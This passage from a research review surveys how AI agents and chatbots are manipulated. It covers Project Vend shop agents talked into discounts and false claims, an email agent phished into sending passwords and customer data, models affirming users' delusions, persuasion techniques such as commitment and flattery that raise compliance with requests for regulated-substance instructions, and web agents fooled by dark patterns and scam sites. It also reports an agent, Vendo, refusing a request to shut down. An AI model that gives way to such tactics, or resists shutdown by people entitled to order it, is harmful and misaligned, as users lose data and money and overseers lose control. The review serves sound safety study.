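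Claudius may have resumed the discounts because it lost track of its decision to end them, rather than because it gave in to pressure. The shop's full history would not fit in the model's context, so Claudius relied on notes, and Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main problems of the first phase. Some of the losses also had causes other than manipulation. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes that were to be sold for less than it had paid, and it often quoted prices without checking costs.

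Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5), better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. After the chief executive was added, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though this may be partly because employees had begun to tire of haggling. The chief executive rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and so shared many of its weaknesses. Making Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer helped more than adding the chief executive.

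Employees then tried other tricks. One claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim and later announced that an employee had been elected the real chief executive. The project's overseers then stepped in. Claudius's acceptance of the claim resembles the results for the deep puzzles in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where models often endorsed a confident claim that they could not easily check. Both agents were also ready to agree a future price for a large order of onions, until another employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

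As interest at Anthropic faded, the company let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases. According to the Journal's account, quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that the reporters had persuaded it to buy for marketing. It also offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes, so its refusals may have been less firm than they had seemed in the office. The Journal's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, whereas an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports a total of more than $1,000 for trials in offices and newsrooms.

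A later agent from Andon Labs, Vendo, did better against journalists. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo while it was buying supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff. Its rejection of the letter suggests progress since the unsupported claim about the vote, but this was a single attempt by different people with a different goal. Claudius had mostly refused dangerous goods from the start, but it lost money by being too generous. It is unclear from the published account whether anyone asked Vendo for a discount.

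Vendo also refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut down and hand control back to a human. That refusal was a success only if the employee lacked the authority to ask, because an agent that resists every attempt to redirect it would also resist its owner. Vendo's clearest failure came from workload, when dozens of simultaneous requests led it to record purchases it had not made.

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes another Andon Labs trial, with much more money at stake. The company gave a Claude-based agent at a San Francisco shop $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage.

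### Deliberate attacks by security companies

In 2026, testers at the security company Mindgard reported that sustained flattery and pressure had led Claude to produce forbidden material. The report shows that a long conversation can lead a model to break a safety rule without technical tricks. Published successes are weak evidence of how often this approach works, because testers naturally publish the conversations that worked. A success also doesn't show that flattery was responsible unless the testers tried conversations of the same length without it.

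*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, shows that an agent can fail without a long conversation. Varonis built an email agent on the OpenClaw platform, ran it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and gave it an inbox of realistic but invented business data. Varonis tried four scams on the agent, each with generic instructions and with strict ones that told it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

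| Scam | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A supposed team lead needs access during an outage | Sent passwords and access keys | Sent passwords and access keys |
| A supposed colleague needs customer data for a presentation | Sent data on 247 customers | Sent data on 247 customers |
| A fake gift card offer | Opened the page and entered made-up details | Blocked |
| A malicious app asks for account access | Blocked | Blocked |

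The two worst failures each took only one email from an outside address. Varonis attributes the first to urgency, arguing that the agent put solving the emergency ahead of checking who had sent the email. But the second email made a casual, routine request and also worked, so urgency was not necessary, and the first email might have obtained the passwords without mentioning an outage. The agent later acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had broken its instructions, but an explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of why it did so.

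The agent was much better at spotting technical deception than false identities. It traced where the malicious app would send the user and stopped, but it did not check whether a message from an unfamiliar address came from the team lead. Varonis does not say how many times it ran each test, so the table shows which failures can happen, but not how often. The company has a commercial interest in alarming results, although it also published the scams that the agent blocked.

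### From single cases to many logs

Moore and colleagues examined chat logs from people who had gone through delusional spirals, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Typically, the person presented a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, and the model affirmed it and sometimes helped build on it. The conversation then escalated because the model kept offering attention and reassurance without the pushback that a friend or therapist would usually give. Some participants lost relationships or careers, and one died by suicide.

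The study makes it unlikely that Brooks's experience was an isolated case. It cannot show how often a model responds badly to such ideas, because people who received a sensible answer and moved on would not have been in the dataset. Court cases are even more selective, because plaintiffs present the passages that support their claims. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026 over weeks of conversations that, he alleges, led him to believe he was Jesus and nearly ended in his death. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), the logs show that ChatGPT kept insisting even after Lines said he was worried that he was delusional. If so, a user's own doubts are not always enough to stop a delusional spiral, but no court has yet tested his claims.

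Almost all the well-known cases involve very long conversations. This pattern would appear even if the risk of failure at each reply stayed constant, because a conversation with 5,000 replies has 500 times as many chances to fail as one with 10.

A model's failure can also make a conversation longer. Someone who believes that the world depends on their discovery has a strong reason to keep talking for 14 hours a day, but would probably have stopped the same afternoon if the chatbot had dismissed the idea. Brooks's 300 hours of conversation may be as much a result of the false story as a cause of it.

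Some failures come early in a conversation. Straight Arrow cites research in which chatbots failed 88% of the time with users who showed symptoms of mental illness, after only about nine turns. Failure was defined broadly and included telling the user that they were definitely fine. By contrast, in an experiment cited in the same article, Anthropic's researchers found that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when these came near the end of a long interaction. However, that experiment tested whether models noticed danger, not whether they gave in to a user.

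Nolan reports an estimate of at least 17 known cases of people falling into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. The estimate includes only cases that became public, and researchers cannot calculate a rate from it without knowing how many similar conversations ended well. To find out how common these failures are, they would need a random sample of all conversations.

The companies could calculate such a rate from their logs, and OpenAI has published figures on sensitive conversations and on how often its models respond as intended. Georgetown Law (2025) objects that OpenAI did not explain its choice of categories or describe in detail how it identified problematic exchanges. OpenAI also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these, so a falling rate might not show that its models had improved.

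## Experiments with techniques that persuade people

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of flattery, urgency or a claim of authority, which is rarely possible with chat logs. In the largest experiment, techniques that persuade people also made models break safety rules more often. Similar appeals had little additional effect when a user was pushing a wrong answer, and one well-known technique worked on some models but backfired on others.

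### Seven principles of persuasion

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups persuasion techniques under seven principles: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (what other people do) and unity (a shared identity). In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested all seven on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning mode on. For each principle, they wrote prompts that used it and control prompts of similar length, tone and context that did not.

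Every prompt asked for help making one of six regulated substances. The team ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. A judge model rated each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Compliance rose from 35.3% with control prompts to 51.3% with persuasive ones. Both figures seem to include partial help, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026).

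Commitment had the largest effect. When the model first granted an easier request of the same kind, compliance with the real request rose from 47% to 83%. Praising the model (liking) raised compliance from 19% to 26%, and doing it a favour (reciprocity) raised it from 24% to 31%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment accounts for about a third of the total effect. When it is excluded, average compliance rises from about 34% to 46%.

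### Why the principles cannot be ranked

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading these results as a ranking, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle. When they tested the same models on the same substances with control prompts that left out the principle, compliance still ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the wording, a 38-point spread that is larger than the effect of any principle.

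The effect of a single principle can also vary widely. The unity principle raised compliance from 23% to 45% on average, but in one case reported by Knowledge at Wharton, attributing the request to a relative instead of a stranger raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%.

The principles ranked differently in the team's pilot study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). In 28,000 conversations, the pilot asked an older model, GPT-4o mini, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%. Scarcity, in the form of a time limit, raised compliance with the insult request from 13% to 85%, but in the 2026 study scarcity raised compliance only from 54% to 63%. Social proof could add little in the pilot because compliance was already 90% with the control prompt. It rose to 96%, compared with a rise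 from 57% to 76% in 2026.

The overall effect was about 40 percentage points in the pilot and 16 in the later study. Knowledge at Wharton takes this as a sign that newer models are harder to persuade. That may be true, but the requests also changed between the studies, and an insult is much milder than instructions for making a drug. It is also unclear how much reasoning mode helped in the 2026 study, because the team did not run the same models with it switched off.

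### Requests that leave room for an effect

Before the main experiment, Meincke and colleagues ran a trial on many substances and kept only those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This was sensible because persuasion cannot raise a rate that is already 100% and may not visibly raise one that is close to zero. But it means that the 16-point increase does not apply to every forbidden request.

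Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, which multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.9. If it had the same effect on the odds of a request that a model grants 1% of the time, compliance would rise only to 1.9%. The experiment did not test such requests, so the effect on their odds could be larger or smaller.

The wording of the prompts also made an effect more likely. The models sometimes recognised a persuasion attempt and mentioned it in their reasoning. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance fell sharply when this happened, so for newer models they had to make some cues, such as time pressure, less obvious. The 16 points therefore measure the effect of fairly skilled wording, and a clumsy attempt might work less well than simply asking.

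### Asking for less, or for more

Commitment is a foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request and moves to a larger one. In the example that Meincke and colleagues published, the control prompt had no earlier turn, so it was shorter than the commitment version and had no compliant reply in its context.

The extra turn alone probably does not explain the effect. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put a neutral factual question before a request that models sometimes refuse. Compliance fell in all nine models tested, including the three that Meincke and colleagues used. A history of granting similar requests seems to raise compliance, which fits the finding by Yang, Hong and colleagues that invented acceptances in the history had this effect.

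Jordan mainly studied the opposite technique, door-in-the-face, in which the user makes a large request, lets the model refuse it and then asks for something smaller. In the original experiment with people, this raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%, although later reviews found a much smaller average effect.

The smaller request in each pair in Jordan's test asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, for example by asking which one deserved a particular criticism. The larger request asked the model to rank every institution of that type, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. The test used 60 pairs of requests, and each model answered each one ten times under each condition.

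| Model | Asked directly | After a neutral question | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
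| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The technique made four Claude models answer more often than when they were asked directly, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer less often. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough to be due to chance. Jordan's choice of questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused does not explain why the models differed. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost as many of these questions as Opus 5 did, yet the technique lowered its rate and raised Opus 5's.

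Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with their previous reply, so the result depends on how much the model refused to do. A model that declined to give a full ranking of institutions can still name one without contradicting itself, unless it refused to judge institutions at all.

These requests were for opinions, so answering them is not necessarily a safety failure. The technique did not significantly increase any model's compliance with requests from public safety benchmarks, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points. Most of the benchmark requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models complied every time with 263 of the rewritten versions. Changing what the user asked for affected compliance far more than changing the order of the requests.

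### Little extra effect on wrong answers

The scripted experiments by Yang and colleagues seem to contradict the results on regulated substances. When the user only repeated the answer they were pushing, models ended up adopting it in 15.0% of conversations. The rate was 12.9% when the user added a fallacious argument and 13.2% when they added an emotional statement. In comparisons of the same model on the same question, the arguments lowered the rate by 3.6 percentage points and the emotional statements by 3.2.

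Within these averages, the rate varied by kind of pressure. It was 17.4% when the user claimed that everyone else agreed, 16.5% when the user had already been acting on the answer for months, and 15.9% when the user claimed expertise. With about 1,430 conversations for each kind of pressure, these increases over plain repetition could be due to chance. An ultimatum, in which the user said the model must either agree or not care about helping, lowered the rate to 9.1%, a drop too large to be due to chance.

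Yang and colleagues tested claims of popularity and expertise, which resemble the social proof and authority techniques tested by Meincke and colleagues. Claims of popularity produced an increase of about 2 points, compared with 19 for social proof, and claims of expertise produced an increase of about 1 point, compared with 10 for authority. Several differences between the studies could account for the gap.

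The conclusions of these studies depend partly on their controls. In the drug study's controls, the user made a request without using the persuasion principle. In Yang and colleagues' control, the user asserted the wrong answer three times, so the comparison measured only what an argument added to repeated assertion. Hu and Qu's results suggest that it would add little, since a bare assertion attributed to no one overturned most of their models' correct answers. In Jordan's study, comparing the door-in-the-face technique with the neutral-question condition instead of the direct request would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models.

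The task limited how much the wording could change the result, because models almost never gave up simple facts. But this limit cannot be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed the effect of pressure to vary with the type of question. Removing the kind of pressure from it reduced the measure of fit by 0.009, compared with 0.485 for the type of question. However, the analysis grouped all the fallacies together, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. The two tasks may also differ in how relevant a social cue is, since an expert's involvement can make a doubtful request look more legitimate but does not change the clues in a logic puzzle.

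**The number of turns** is the weakest explanation. Models that yielded mostly did so right after the first push, and the kind of pressure still mattered very little when Yang and colleagues counted models that yielded at any point. The largest effect in the drug study also needed two turns rather than one.

Yang and colleagues used blunt, fixed sentences, while Meincke and colleagues adjusted some of theirs to make the tactic less obvious. If models resist tactics they recognise, this could explain why an ultimatum worked less well than repetition.

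The two studies also tested commitment differently. Yang and colleagues had the user falsely claim that the model had already agreed, and the rate was 13.1%, slightly below that for plain repetition. In the drug study, the model really had granted an earlier request. A model's own words in the context may therefore influence it more than a user's claim about them, though only a test of both on the same task could confirm this.

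Emotional statements did affect the model's answers in some conversations about personal choices. After the first push, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's preferred option 85% of the time when the user reported feeling joyful. When the same user then reported feeling worried, the rate fell to 30%. The rate at that turn was 72% when the user had felt hopeless throughout. A change of mood can be a good reason to reconsider advice about how to spend an evening, so the drop is not clearly a sign of manipulation.

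### Anger and begging in price negotiations

Giving in during a negotiation costs money. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models buy products from a seller played by another model, Qwen3 30B. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller a secret cost. If the budget is $50 and the cost is $30, a buyer who pays $40 captures half of the $20 difference.

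The seller either had no extra instruction or was told to beg, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer. The table shows the average share each buyer captured.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging seller | Insulting seller | Unyielding seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 44% | 42% | 14% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 37% | 34% | 11% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning on | 33% | 29% | 10% | 1% |
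| Qwen3 30B, trained to negotiate | 84% | 70% | 50% | 13% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the untrained models' results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". There is little evidence of this in GPT-5.4, whose share fell by only two points, which could be chance. The model they had trained to negotiate lost 14 points but still did far better than the others.

Insults seem to have made the buyers pay much more, but the instruction to be aggressive may also have made the seller hold out for a higher price. The results with the unyielding seller show how much a seller can raise the price through stubbornness without insults. To isolate the effect of the insults, researchers would have to fix the seller's offers in advance and change only the language around them.

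*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reversed the roles by giving the buyer an emotion and leaving the seller without one. Buyers who showed a fixed negative emotion often paid less than buyers with no assigned emotion, but the effect depended on the model playing the seller. GPT-5 mini conceded more to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek V3.1 to sadness and fear. Fixed emotions affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least.

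All three sellers conceded more when a search program had optimised the buyer's sequence of emotions. But the program optimised the sequence against these same sellers, so the advantage might be smaller against an unfamiliar one. The tests also covered only 20 products, and an emotional buyer may make different offers as well as use different language.

Showing anger can also make a negotiator less likely to reach a deal. *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) gave emotions to both sides in negotiations over 350 products, using five older models. Sellers cut their prices fastest for angry buyers, but those buyers reached a deal only 0.39% of the time, compared with 15.33% for neutral buyers and 28.91% for happy ones. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was too small for any acceptable deal, which kept all the rates low.

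The angry buyers mostly failed because they walked away. The buyer made the final decision, and angry buyers rejected the deal in 87% of their negotiations. These negotiations were also less than half as long as those with happy buyers. The speed of the seller's price cuts is averaged per round, so it may look higher when a negotiation ends before the seller's concessions slow down. The experiment clearly shows that an instruction to be angry changes the behavior of the model that receives it, but gives weaker evidence of how the other side responds to anger.

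### Same words, same reasons or same feelings

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that the models act as if they had human motives. Readers can easily confuse three claims about this behaviour: that models respond to the same words as people do, that they respond for the same reasons, and that they feel something when they respond.

The experiments support the claim about words, within limits. All seven principles raised compliance in three models from different developers. But the study included no human participants for comparison, and Jordan's results show that a technique that persuades people can have the opposite effect on a model.

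There is much less evidence that persuasion works on models for the same reasons it works on people. Meincke and colleagues say they do not know why it works on models. Their most plausible explanation is that models learn from human writing that people defer to experts and return favours, and that training on human feedback then rewards socially agreeable replies. A model could learn this pattern without any wish to please or to belong. It could also treat an expert's name as evidence that a request is legitimate, rather than defer to the expert.

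Comparing the influence of people with that of other AIs might help to separate these explanations. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if a survey of people supports it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. Imitation of human writing would predict this result, whereas a need to fit in with one's own group would predict the reverse if a model's group is other AIs. However, they gave no figures, and the pilot provides slight evidence against their claim. Its social-proof prompt, which included how many other language models had complied, raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 90% to 96%.

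None of these experiments measured feelings. Luca and colleagues state that they do not assume models experience emotions, and they treat anger or happiness only as an instruction. Meincke and colleagues describe models as lacking subjective experience, but their data cannot establish this because a compliance rate measures only what a model wrote.

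## People and models put to the same test

Researchers who gave people and models the same tasks got mixed results on which were easier to manipulate. Models did better than people at judging fraudulent investments. On misleading web pages, they did about as badly as people in one study and much worse in another. If models feel nothing, nobody can frighten them, shame them or wear them out, which might make them harder to manipulate than people over a long conversation. None of these tests lasted long enough to compare endurance.

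### The case for an advantage

A swindler exploits things the victim has or wants. Someone who has been on the phone for ten hours wants the call to end. Someone who has already sent money may be too ashamed to admit it, and may send more in the hope of getting it back. A lonely person may value a stranger's attention more than their own savings. A model has no body, savings, reputation among friends or past to hide, and it does not get tired over hundreds of replies.

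The argument is strongest when the person and the model have the same knowledge. An attacker can't use methods that exploit fear, greed, shame, loneliness or fatigue on a model that lacks them. Unless some methods work only on the model, it should be at least as hard to manipulate as the person.

Several researchers have made parts of this argument. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, suggests that models may give firmer warnings than people partly because they feel no social pressure to soften bad news. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, found that countdown timers and similar cues had no detectable effect on web agents, and infer that an agent does not feel rushed the way a person does. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, also note that agents lack emotions and fatigue, but as a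 reason for caution about using agents in place of people in research, not as evidence that agents resist manipulation.

Other researchers doubt there is a general advantage. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, argue that the reasoning and adaptability that make agents capable may also make them easier to manipulate. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, conclude that neither people nor agents are resilient in all cases.

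### Replies to the argument

An attacker may be able to manipulate a model that feels nothing. The persuasion principles that Meincke and colleagues tested made models more likely to comply, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing how people respond to such appeals. A model can also act as if it had something to lose, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail test.

The argument also assumes that the attacker gains no new methods, but models have weaknesses that people mostly lack. Roy and colleagues call a web agent a confused deputy, a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. They use the term because the agent can mistake text on a page for an instruction from the user. A person who reads "enter your password to continue", by contrast, knows that the website wrote it.

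People also learn from experience. Some participants in *SusBench* said that years of internet use had taught them to close pop-ups and ignore guilt-inducing messages. A model without a memory feature doesn't remember an attacker's earlier conversations, but the attacker does, so a trick that worked once can keep working until developers retrain the model against it.

Attackers can also practise on a copy of a model before they approach a real user, which a swindler cannot do with a human victim. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* describes a system that can generate thousands of hostile test sites in hours, and reports tests of such sites on twelve models. The system is meant for safety testing, but a criminal could build something similar. If one page design in 1,000 reliably deceived a given model, an attacker who tried 3,000 designs in private would have a 95%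 chance of finding at least one that worked.

Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. A scam that deceives 13% of people will deceive about 130 of every 1,000 targets. But if all 1,000 rely on the same model, a scam page that reliably deceives the model could harm nearly all of them. Two groups with the same average risk can therefore face very different worst cases.

These replies show that an advantage is not guaranteed, but they do not show that models are easier to manipulate overall. Whether they are depends on how strong each weakness is in practice.

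### Advice about fraudulent investments

The best evidence for an advantage comes from Powdthavee's preregistered experiment, in which people and models advised an investor. Three of the twelve investments were ordinary, such as an index fund, and three were risky but legal. The other six were fraudulent or came with implausible promises, such as returns of 40% a year with no volatility. The investor either asked for an honest assessment or was enthusiastic from the start, and in both cases argued for the investment in later turns.

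Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3, acted as advisers in 3,360 conversations of up to three turns. In April 2026, 1,201 adults in the United States played the same role. The table shows how often each group endorsed an investment in the first reply.

| Investment | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| Risky but legal | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Fraudulent or implausible | 13.3–14.1% | 0% |

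The models were more cautious than people about every kind of investment, including those they should have endorsed. This caution explains much of the gap on fraudulent investments, but the models were also better at telling these from ordinary ones. If they had been as good as people at this, and differed only in having lower odds of endorsing either kind, their 44.1% endorsement rate for ordinary investments would imply a rate of about 3% for fraudulent ones. That would be more than 50 of the 1,680 conversations, but they endorsed none.

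No model endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first reply, but in later turns models switched to endorsing one in 9 of 3,350 observations. They also sometimes stopped warning the investor without endorsing the investment. Powdthavee reports that people dropped their warnings two to four times as often as models. The rates were 15.7–25.5% for people and 0–7.9% for models, depending on the kind of fraud and how the investor opened the conversation.

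This second gap is less certain because the two groups were scored differently. The people reported whether they had given a warning, while GPT-4o judged the models' replies. When GPT-4o also judged the people's written replies to the enthusiastic investor, their rate fell to 4.1–12.3%, which overlaps the models' range. That check left out the 28.8% of participants whose second reply was off-topic or too short, or contained no assessment. Most of them reported that they were still warning the investor.

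On a five-point scale, GPT-4o mini's warnings started at an average of 4.37 and weakened by 2.33 points after the first push, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. The investor's approach made little difference, whether it was expressing enthusiasm or commitment, or appealing to research, popularity or authority. This matches Yang and colleagues' result for wrong answers.

The experiment is evidence that these models gave safer advice than lay people, but it does little to explain why. People endorsed fraudulent investments almost as often when the investor asked neutrally (13.3%) as when the investor was enthusiastic (14.1%), so their main problem was failing to recognise fraud rather than giving in to pressure. They were also advising someone else, with none of their own money at stake and no particular reason to feel afraid, lonely or tired.

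Better knowledge, rather than a lack of emotions, could explain the models' results. The frauds closely followed regulators' descriptions, and the models' training data may have included many such warnings. Most of the participants scored well on a short test of financial literacy, but they were not professionals. Licensed advisers might have done as well as the models, and more ambiguous frauds might have deceived more people and more models.

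### Misleading web pages

Dark patterns are web page designs that steer users into choices they did not intend. A shop might add insurance to an order unless the customer unticks a box, or falsely claim that an offer ends in five minutes. Cuvin and colleagues built 600 tasks with such designs and took 100 more from real websites. They tested six agents, which could take at most 15 steps per task, and recruited 200 people for comparison.

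The dark patterns led agents to make unwanted choices in 59.6–78.5% of the generated tasks, and people in 31.0%. Without the dark patterns, neither group made those choices. The table lists the results by type of design.

| Design | Example | Agents that fell for it | People who fell for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A false deadline | 50.0–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Social proof | False signs of popularity | 60.0–94.1% | 17.7% |
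| Obstruction | Extra barriers to the choice the user wants | 85.7–100% | 44.0% |
| Misdirection | Confusing wording or visual emphasis | 47.4–65.6% | 23.3% |
| Forced action | A step that only looks compulsory | 45.5–72.2% | 33.8% |
| Sneaking | An extra item added to the order | 50.0–86.2% | 54.5% |

The results for urgency and social proof count strongly against the advantage argument. These designs exploit people's fear of missing out and their wish to follow others, yet they worked on agents at least twice as often as on people. Only one agent, which ran OpenAI's o3, did better than people on any type of design, and it did so only on sneaking.

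Guo and colleagues found no such gap. They added dark patterns to 55 live shopping and service websites and tested five agents and 29 people. The participants thought they were in a study of online shopping, and 25 believed the designs came from the websites. Overall, the designs worked on people in 32.5% of cases and on agents in 31.7–37.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows how often five of the nine types of dark pattern worked, calculated from the published avoidance rates.

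| Design | Agents that fell for it | People who fell for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 85.3–91.7% | 82.4% |
| Preselected option | 63.3–86.7% | 55.9% |
| Trick wording | 47.7–65.9% | 53.3% |
| Guilt-inducing wording | 2.9–17.1% | 14.7% |
| Fake social proof | 6.1–7.4% | 9.1% |

People and agents both did poorly against designs that concealed something and well against designs that openly applied pressure. With only 29 young, well-educated participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the groups, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the difference in *DECEPTICON*.

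### Why the two studies disagree about agents

People fell for about a third of the designs in both studies, but the results for agents differed, even when the agents ran on the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for 93.3% of the social-proof designs in *DECEPTICON* but only 6.1% in *SusBench*. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the pages, the tasks or the software that connected the model to the browser.

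The results probably differ because the misleading information seemed useful for some tasks and not others. In *SusBench*'s published example of social proof, the page claimed that a free trial was popular, but the agent could click "No, thanks" and continue its task. In one *DECEPTICON* task, the user asked for the best air fryer, so a claim about a particular air fryer could look like useful evidence. Similarly, false memories influenced related tasks much more than unrelated ones.

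Cuvin and colleagues may also have put agents at a disadvantage in how they generated tasks. They had an agent attempt each task and used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid, which partly fitted the designs to agents rather than people. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because agents also did worse than people on the designs from real websites, falling for 55.0–71.4% of them, compared with 33.4% for people.

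The study by Tang and colleagues is closer to *SusBench*. All six of their agents resisted false urgency, shaming and social proof, but so did every person who faced those designs without an agent's help. The agents rarely showed signs of recognising the manipulation. GPT-4o, for example, avoided an emotional appeal because it chose the first item with a reasonable price. An agent that avoids an appeal this way is counted as resistant, but it might give in if the appeal were attached to the first item.

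People and agents often failed on the same designs for different reasons. People skimmed the page or followed habits from other websites, while agents concentrated on finishing the task. When a shop added an extra item to the order, 70% of people dealt with it. Claude 3.7 noticed the duplicate and went to checkout anyway. Each agent attempted each task once, and only about 11 people did each task alone, so the individual rates are rough.

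Cuvin and colleagues also report that more capable models were more vulnerable. As Qwen 2.5 VL grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the share of tasks in which the dark pattern succeeded rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. But the smallest version completed the user's task only 11.7% of the time, so in about half of its attempts neither the task nor the dark pattern succeeded. Part of the increase may therefore reflect greater competence, because an agent that fails before it reaches the dark pattern can't be manipulated by it.

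Longer reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell for 37.6% of the designs with a small reasoning allowance and 71.2% with a large one. In the air fryer task, it dismissed an urgent pop-up as marketing when the allowance was small. With a large allowance, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a sign that the product was good. More reasoning made no clear difference for o3. In Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles, however, reasoning mode eliminated yielding. The results may differ because a model can check a claim about a puzzle against the clues, but has only the seller's page to check a claim about an air fryer.

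### Judging a scam and acting on one

Models resisted fraud when they gave advice but often fell for misleading designs when they used a website. To directly compare judging with acting, researchers need to test the same models on the same sites. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScamWorld* with 363 scam websites, which they rebuilt from real reports and ran on their own computers. In one test, an agent carried out a task such as paying a rental deposit. In the other, the user asked the model whether the site was legitimate or a scam.

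| Model | Deceived during a task | Recognised the scam when asked | Called a legitimate site a scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% |

When asked directly, the models also recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them during a task. Models that recognised more scams were not deceived less often. Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised the fewest scams but was among the least often deceived, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% and was deceived most often.

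Part of the gap arises because asking a model whether a site is a scam suggests that it might be. In a test on three of the models, they were deceived 24 percentage points less often when the user's request included a one-sentence warning. The models therefore often had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it unless the request raised the subject.

In 220 of the 492 runs in which a site deceived an agent (45%), the agent had named a specific risk before taking the final step, so lack of suspicion does not explain every failure. One agent questioned a deposit to a private owner, then paid it even though the site stated that the money would not count towards the rent. Agents that voiced a concern and went ahead usually gave the user's request as their reason. Other agents treated the same kind of request as a limit on what they could accept. On 105 tasks, different models raised the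 same main concern but made opposite decisions, so a site that deceives every copy of one model may still fail to deceive another.

Roy and colleagues found a similar gap with older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Their benchmark, Scammer4U, has 91 fake sites that try to collect sensitive data such as card numbers, passwords and US social security numbers. Agents given no privacy instructions submitted such data in 54–93% of sessions, depending on the model. Neither adding urgency nor replacing a form with a conversation made a detectable difference.

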